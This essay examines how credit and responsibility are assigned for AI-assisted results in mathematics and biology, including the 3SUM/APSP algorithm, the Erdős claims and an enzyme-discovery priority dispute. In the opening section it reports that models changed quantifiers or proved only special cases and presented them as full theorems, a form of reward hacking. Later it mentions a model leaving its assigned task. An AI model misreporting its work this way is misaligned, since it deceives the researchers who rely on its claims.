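It can be hard to tell cheating from error in mathematics too. The QED paper reports that models sometimes changed a quantifier, added an assumption or proved only a special case, then presented the result as the original theorem. It calls this a form of reward hacking, getting a high score without doing the intended task.

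First Proof's third problem was to find a random process with a given long-run distribution, without using the formula for that distribution in the process's rules. The best attempts in the organisers' tests used a standard method that builds the rules from that formula. A model could have done this to dodge the question or because it misunderstood the restriction.

Daniel Litt told Scientific American that students aren't trying to make errors, whereas "the models are not very honest". He has good reason to complain about models that overstate the results they cite or bury mistakes in tedious calculations. But a reader can't tell from a wrong proof alone whether the model misrepresented its work.

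The raw trace would be better evidence, because a rewritten trace may no longer show whether a run had noted a weakness in its solution. In problem 2, some runs reported that they had solved only a weaker version. If another run noted the same weakness in its trace but then presented its solution as complete, that would be a false report. An honest error would be more likely if neither the trace nor the solution mentioned the weakness.

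## Who gets credit for an AI-assisted result

In an ordinary mathematics paper, specific authors take both credit for the result and responsibility for its correctness. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics*, which a working group published in June 2026 and the International Mathematical Union has endorsed, counts this among the values of mathematics. AI systems break this connection between credit and responsibility, because a model can find a proof but can't correct the paper later or lose its reputation over a mistake.

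Mathematicians' careers depend on credit. In *The Leiden Declaration*, the Substack writer profbachman points out that years of work on a theorem directly earn only a line on a CV. Grants, invitations and promotions follow only if other people credit the author, often by citing the theorem.

### Who did what

At least seven tasks go into a result, and a different person or system can do each one. The table compares four cases: OpenAI's October papers, Levent Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis, Liu's theorem about random rotations, and the faster algorithms for two classic computing problems in *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026).

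| Part | October papers | Riemann hypothesis | Faster algorithms | Random rotations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Posing the problem | Mostly earlier mathematicians | Riemann | Earlier computer scientists | Liu |
| Steering | Mostly nobody after one prompt | Alpöge | Nobody | Liu |
| Finding the decisive step | OpenAI's model | Claude, by Alpöge's account | Claude | Liu and Codex, hard to separate |
| Checking | Lean, for some papers | Lean, run by volunteers | The two authors, then Lean | Liu and AI agents, unfinished |
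| Explaining | Mostly nobody so far | Other mathematicians, unfinished | The two authors | Liu and Codex |
| Answering for errors | OpenAI | Alpöge | The two authors | Liu |
| Earlier work | Differs by paper | Stepanov's method and much modern number theory | Matrix methods from 1981–82 and later reductions | Recent work by Pillai, Smith and Vaikuntanathan |

The entries for the Riemann hypothesis rely heavily on Alpöge's account. Academics have a career reason to play down a model's share of the work, but Alpöge works for the company that sells the model, so he may have an incentive to overstate it. Nothing suggests he exaggerated, but readers would need the transcript to judge how much his guidance mattered.

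### OpenAI as an author

The October papers list "OpenAI" as their only author. In his post on Proofs and Prompts, Benjamin Friedman calls it highly unusual for a company to be the author of a mathematical paper. He thinks OpenAI kept its mathematicians anonymous to show off the creative powers of its product.

AI companies have signed technical reports this way for years, so OpenAI may have followed the custom of its field. Mathematicians have also used group names. Since 2009, volunteers have worked on problems together online and published as D. H. J. Polymath, but their discussions are public, so anyone can look up who suggested what.

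OpenAI had argued in August that claiming human authorship of a proof that an AI system generated entirely by itself "would misrepresent both the system's contribution" and the nature of human intellectual work. The company still took responsibility for the proofs' correctness.

The argument is a good reason not to name people as the discoverers of such a proof, but it doesn't justify leaving their names out altogether. People at OpenAI chose the October problems, set up the runs and decided what to publish. The name "OpenAI" covers these people, the model and the company that paid for the computing, so readers can't tell their contributions apart.

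A company name works better for assigning responsibility, as OpenAI's withdrawals and corrections in October showed. But a reader stuck on page 40 can't ask a named person who claims to understand the argument.

The Leiden Declaration says that credit belongs to people and "should not be given to automated systems". OpenAI's practice is partly consistent with this, because OpenAI named itself as the author rather than its model. But the Declaration doesn't adequately explain who should get credit for a proof that no person found. It rightly says that any AI result depends on a great deal of human labour, but much of that labour was done by the people whose papers the model learned from, and there are too many of them to list as authors.

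### Alman and Vassilevska Williams's paper

3SUM is the problem of deciding whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero. The textbook method takes about n² steps for n numbers, and for decades nobody could lower the exponent. All-pairs shortest paths (APSP) is the problem of finding the shortest route between every pair of points in a network, and the textbook method takes about n³ steps for n points. Researchers came to assume that neither exponent could be lowered, and used this assumption to argue that many other problems are hard too.

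Alman and Vassilevska Williams lower the exponents to 1.9992 and 2.9995. For a billion numbers, n^0.0008 is about 1.017, so the new 3SUM method would save less than 2% of the steps even if it had no overhead. But any fixed reduction in the exponent refutes the assumption.

The paper ends with an unusually clear account of who did what. An Anthropic employee had asked an internal model to verify and improve some cryptographic constructions whose security depends on a related problem being hard. The model instead developed the fast algorithm, in a session of 16 million output tokens with no human input. In September, Anthropic shared the algorithm with Alman and Vassilevska Williams under a confidentiality agreement and offered them compensation. The two simplified and strengthened it, found further consequences and wrote the paper, with Claude's help on the writing, figures and mathematical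 details. An internal Anthropic model then checked the main results in Lean.

The model's algorithm modifies a method for multiplying long, thin matrices that Don Coppersmith published in 1982. Coppersmith's method, which uses an identity Arnold Schönhage published in 1981, calculates every entry of the product. Only some entries matter here, so the new algorithm skips operations that contribute only to the others.

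A footnote makes it easier to judge what the model added. Alman and Vassilevska Williams had already tried similar approaches with other identities, without success, so the idea of skipping operations was not new to them. They seem to have lacked the knowledge that it works with Schönhage's identity. In Gowers's terms, the missing hint could have been very short, although before the discovery nobody knew which identity to try or whether any would work.

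Humans did most of the work of connecting the matrix problem to 3SUM and APSP. Researchers, including Vassilevska Williams herself, had built reductions, which are procedures for turning one problem into another. They did so to show that the matrix problem must be hard, because anyone who solved it quickly could also solve 3SUM and APSP quickly. Once the model found a fast algorithm for the matrix problem, the same reductions produced faster algorithms for the other two. The model had also found a reduction of its own, but the paper uses known ones.

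Alman and Vassilevska Williams added a version that can look up single entries on request, and used it to refute three more conjectures. Another paper, *A simplified proof of polynomial improvements for 3SUM and APSP* (2026), followed within the month and cites the original result under Alman and Vassilevska Williams's names, as is normal. They will therefore get credit for the discovery in citation counts, although their abstract says that Claude made it.

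### Taking responsibility for a proof

Alman and Vassilevska Williams take full responsibility for a proof they reworked themselves. Liu also takes responsibility for his paper on random rotations, although he has not finished checking it.

An author can take responsibility for a proof by vouching for it, meaning that they have checked it and believe it, or by promising to deal with objections and publish corrections. Liu makes this promise, and says he will record corrections and the progress of the human checking in later versions, but he vouches only for the parts he has reviewed. This seems a reasonable way to publish unfinished work, provided that readers notice the difference between vouching for a proof and promising to correct it.

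Acuaviva and Acuaviva (2026) set a higher standard in *Mathematical Discovery in the Wild*, which presents AI-generated proofs about Banach spaces. They write that authorship and responsibility must stay with people who understand a result well enough to explain, defend and correct it. By this standard, Liu qualifies for the overall structure of his proof but not yet for all its technical sections, and there may be no one who qualifies for many of the October papers.

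If only such people could be authors, some correct proofs would have no author. It might be better to let authors publish with a statement like Liu's, and to let someone else get credit for supplying the missing understanding.

### The Erdős announcement of October 2025

In October 2025, Kevin Weil, a vice president at OpenAI, posted that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten previously unsolved Erdős problems and made progress on eleven others. Thomas Bloom, whose website lists the problems, objected that the post badly misrepresented the results. GPT-5 had found published solutions that his site hadn't recorded. Weil deleted the post.

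GPT-5 had still done something useful by finding the papers, and Bloom could now update his site. Old solutions can be very hard to find, especially if their authors used different terminology or never mentioned Erdős. But the credit for solving the problems belonged to the people who wrote the papers.

A literature search can change a claimed contribution in several ways:

| What the search finds | What remains of the claim |
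|---|---|
| The same proof | A rediscovery, or possibly a copy |
| A different proof of the same theorem | A new proof, which may be simpler or more general |
| A weaker theorem | The improvement |
| The method, used on another problem | A new application |
| Nothing | Perhaps the whole claim |

The theorem is equally true in every row, but an existing proof also weakens the evidence about the model's ability, because the model may have read that proof in training. A person can usually say whether they had read an earlier paper, but a model's statement about its sources is much less reliable, so someone has to compare the model's proof with the existing one.

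A search that finds no earlier solution is weaker evidence that a result is new than people may expect. Suppose that 30% of a list of problems already have a published solution, and that a search would find 80% of those solutions. Of the problems where the search finds nothing, about 8% still have a published solution (0.06 out of 0.76). If a laboratory announced solutions to 100 of these problems, about eight would not be new. Google DeepMind's count of new solutions to Erdős problems shrank as further searches found earlier solutions.

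### The CRISPR-like enzyme system

Unpublished work makes priority harder to establish, because no literature search can find it. On September 23, 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude agents had found an enzyme system in viruses that infect bacteria. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) says the discovery was made "with only high-level direction from our scientists".

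According to Recul's *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (2026), about 950 agents searched a DNA database for 21 hours. They gathered more than 200,000 reverse transcriptases (enzymes that write DNA from RNA), picked out 3,500 candidate systems and wrote reports on 20 of them. The system Anthropic announced combines a reverse transcriptase that earlier studies had identified, a neighbouring gene and a long row of evenly spaced DNA repeats. The repeats resemble part of CRISPR, the bacterial system behind a well-known gene-editing tool. Nobody knows what the new system does, and no experiment has shown that it can edit genes.

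Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a biologist who did his doctorate at the University of Copenhagen, says he found the same thing earlier. In September he said he had worked on the system for four years and suspected Anthropic had benefited from his work, according to *Claude'un keşfettiği açıklanan enzim sistemini 4 yıldır çalışan biyolog* (2026), Anadolu Ajansı's Turkish summary of a New York Times report. The Irish Times' reprint of that report, *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), adds that his team had been sharing its research with Claude.

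Recul reports that Mestre kept drafts of his dissertation and his analyses in a private Claude account. He told CNN in October that the two pieces of work are "essentially the same finding". He doesn't claim that Anthropic deliberately took his work, and says he couldn't prove it. He thinks it more plausible that prior knowledge and human direction played a much larger part in the search than the phrase "autonomous discovery" implies.

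Anthropic says its scientists wrote the initial prompt and later did the laboratory work, while the agents decided for themselves which candidates looked interesting. It says Claude appears to be the first to notice the repeats and the partner protein. According to The New York Times, Anthropic also said in September that it had not trained Claude on users' transcripts and that its biology team cannot access them. Anthropic did not respond to CNN's request for comment in October.

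The dispute involves three questions, and each needs different evidence to settle it. Dated drafts could show whether Mestre noticed the pattern before Claude did. Anthropic's training and access records could show whether his work reached the agents. The prompts and transcripts could show how closely people directed the search.

The answers depend on each other less than people in the public argument suggest. If Mestre was first but his work never reached the agents, Claude made an independent discovery, and only Anthropic's claim of priority is wrong. If experts steered the agents closely, Claude deserves less of the credit, but the team could still have been first.

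Ilya Finkelstein of the University of Texas at Austin notes that Anthropic's preprint has six authors, four of them senior molecular biologists, and says that such systems are good at "grunt work when orchestrated by experts". Anthropic therefore had the expertise to steer the search, but the laboratory work also needed biologists, so their presence on the paper doesn't show that anyone steered it.

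### Dialog reports

In each of these cases, a better record of the work would have answered some of the questions about credit. Eigner and colleagues propose a dialog report, which is a short history of a finished collaboration based on its transcript:

1. The human chooses the audience, the tone and what should stay private.
2. The report numbers every turn of the conversation that has real content, and quotes the human word for word.
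3. It counts the corrections in both directions. A correction is a turn that changed the next technical move, the scope of the work or the conditions for accepting a result.
4. It picks out the inflection points, where the research changed direction. For each one, it quotes the decisive words and lists what the human and the AI contributed.

The report gives no overall "AI share". Eigner and colleagues argue that a conceptual correction, thousands of lines of generated code and an author's final approval have no common unit. They also warn that the counts describe the record and don't measure authorship. They haven't yet produced a report for their own worked example.

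The method suits Liu's paper best. His account of working with Codex is his own reconstruction, so a report based on the transcript could show who proposed each main idea and which of his corrections mattered. A similar report could do the same for Alpöge's work with Claude.

We would learn less from it about the 3SUM session. Humans gave no input after setting the task, so we would have no human corrections to count, although the moment when the model left its assigned task would presumably be an inflection point. Someone would still have to study the trace to find the decisive step.

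For the enzyme system, a dialog report could show how much the scientists steered the agents, but not whether Mestre's work had influenced them in some other way. Because an AI system helps write the report, outsiders can't verify it without also seeing the transcript, which is the same weakness a rewritten trace has.

### Contribution statements, ProofForum and the Leiden Declaration

A contribution statement is much simpler. Many journals already ask authors to list who did what, often with a standard set of roles called CRediT. Eigner and colleagues object that these roles come with no method for working out from the record who made which decision. The statements also depend on honest authors. But Alman and Vassilevska Williams's account shows that even one page can be enough. Each October paper could have included a similar page on who chose the problem, who edited the text and whether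 anyone had read the proof.

Acuaviva and Acuaviva's statement is even more specific. They credit Tomasz Kania with suggesting two of their five problems, Kevin Beanland with two and the first author with one. They report that four of the proofs were essentially correct as ChatGPT 5.5 Pro wrote them. The fifth had the right structure, but they had to reorganise it and fill in parts that the model had only indicated. The original outputs are online, so readers can check this account.

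Such statements describe a paper on the day it comes out, but people may check and explain its results months later. In *ProofForum* (2026), Marco Trombetti, a professor in Naples, describes a website where mathematicians can post AI-generated proofs and others can find gaps, add references, simplify arguments and certify results. He compares it to GitHub, the site where programmers share and revise code. He suggests giving separate credit to the person who generates a proof, the person who verifies it and the person who makes it understandable. He writes that someone who turns fifty opaque pages into five clear ones has made a real intellectual contribution.

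ProofForum would be most useful for the October papers, most of which still need someone to explain them. It might also have prevented the Erdős announcement, because anyone who knew of an older solution could have posted the reference before OpenAI made a public claim. It couldn't have settled Mestre's case, which depends on private drafts.

The site needs readers to check the proofs, though, and they may be scarce. Trombetti has posted AI-generated solutions to group theory problems without checking every detail, which he says is partly the point of the experiment. If many people do the same, the site could end up with far more proofs than readers to check them. Visible credit will attract these readers only if the people who hire and promote them take it into account.

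The Leiden Declaration sets rules for authors instead of creating a new record. Papers should include a section disclosing the tools and computing used. Authors should actively search for the sources behind an AI-generated result and say so if they can't attribute it satisfactorily. If this rule had existed in 2025 and OpenAI had followed it, OpenAI would have checked the literature before the Erdős announcement.

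An explicit statement that the sources are unknown would have helped with the unit-distance proof. Rodrigo Ochigame, a member of the working group, mentions that proof in a passage about "inadequate attribution of related ideas", quoted on siliconreckoner. The companion paper supplied much of the missing history, but most AI results won't have a companion paper. With such a statement, readers would at least know not to assume that an uncited idea is new.

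### When disclosure lowers credit

All these records depend on people being willing to say what a model did. Acuaviva and Acuaviva worry that the mathematical community may punish those who do. If AI help automatically lowers the value of a theorem, and undisclosed help is hard to detect, honest authors lose out to those who keep quiet. The pressure not to disclose is greatest on young researchers, for whom one or two results can decide a job application.

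Authors could have a strong incentive to hide a model's help. Suppose that an author who discloses it loses 30% of the credit for a theorem, while an author who hides it has a 10% chance of being exposed and losing all the credit. The average loss is then 30% for disclosing and 10% for hiding. Disclosing would preserve more credit on average if the risk of exposure rose above 30%, or if the loss from disclosing fell below 10%.

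Acuaviva and Acuaviva want researchers to have less to lose by disclosing their use of AI. They propose judging a theorem by its correctness, novelty, significance and clarity, regardless of how its authors found it, while still requiring them to explain how they did.

This makes sense for judging mathematics, because a theorem is just as true and useful if a model proved it. It is less convincing for hiring, because a department wants to know what a candidate will do next. A theorem that a model proved from a single prompt is weak evidence of that, even if the theorem itself deserves full recognition.

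Giving separate credit for each part would give candidates less reason to hide the model's role. A candidate who chose an excellent problem, repaired the proof and explained it well could get full credit for all three without claiming to have found the argument. Someone who contributed only the prompt would still have a reason to hide the model's role. For them, the better remedy is to make exposure more likely, for example by asking candidates to explain their proofs in person.

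Nobody seems to have measured how much AI use authors hide. Tim Gehrunger's study of arXiv papers suggests that disclosure is fairly common, but it doesn't measure how many other authors used AI without disclosing it. Minor help with the writing is also easier to admit than a model's discovery of the main idea.

Acuaviva and Acuaviva raise a second concern, which better records wouldn't solve. Researchers may keep their best ideas away from AI systems for fear that a model will make the decisive contribution and they will lose the credit. This would slow mathematics even if everyone were honest, and the researchers would risk someone else giving the same problem to a model and publishing first.
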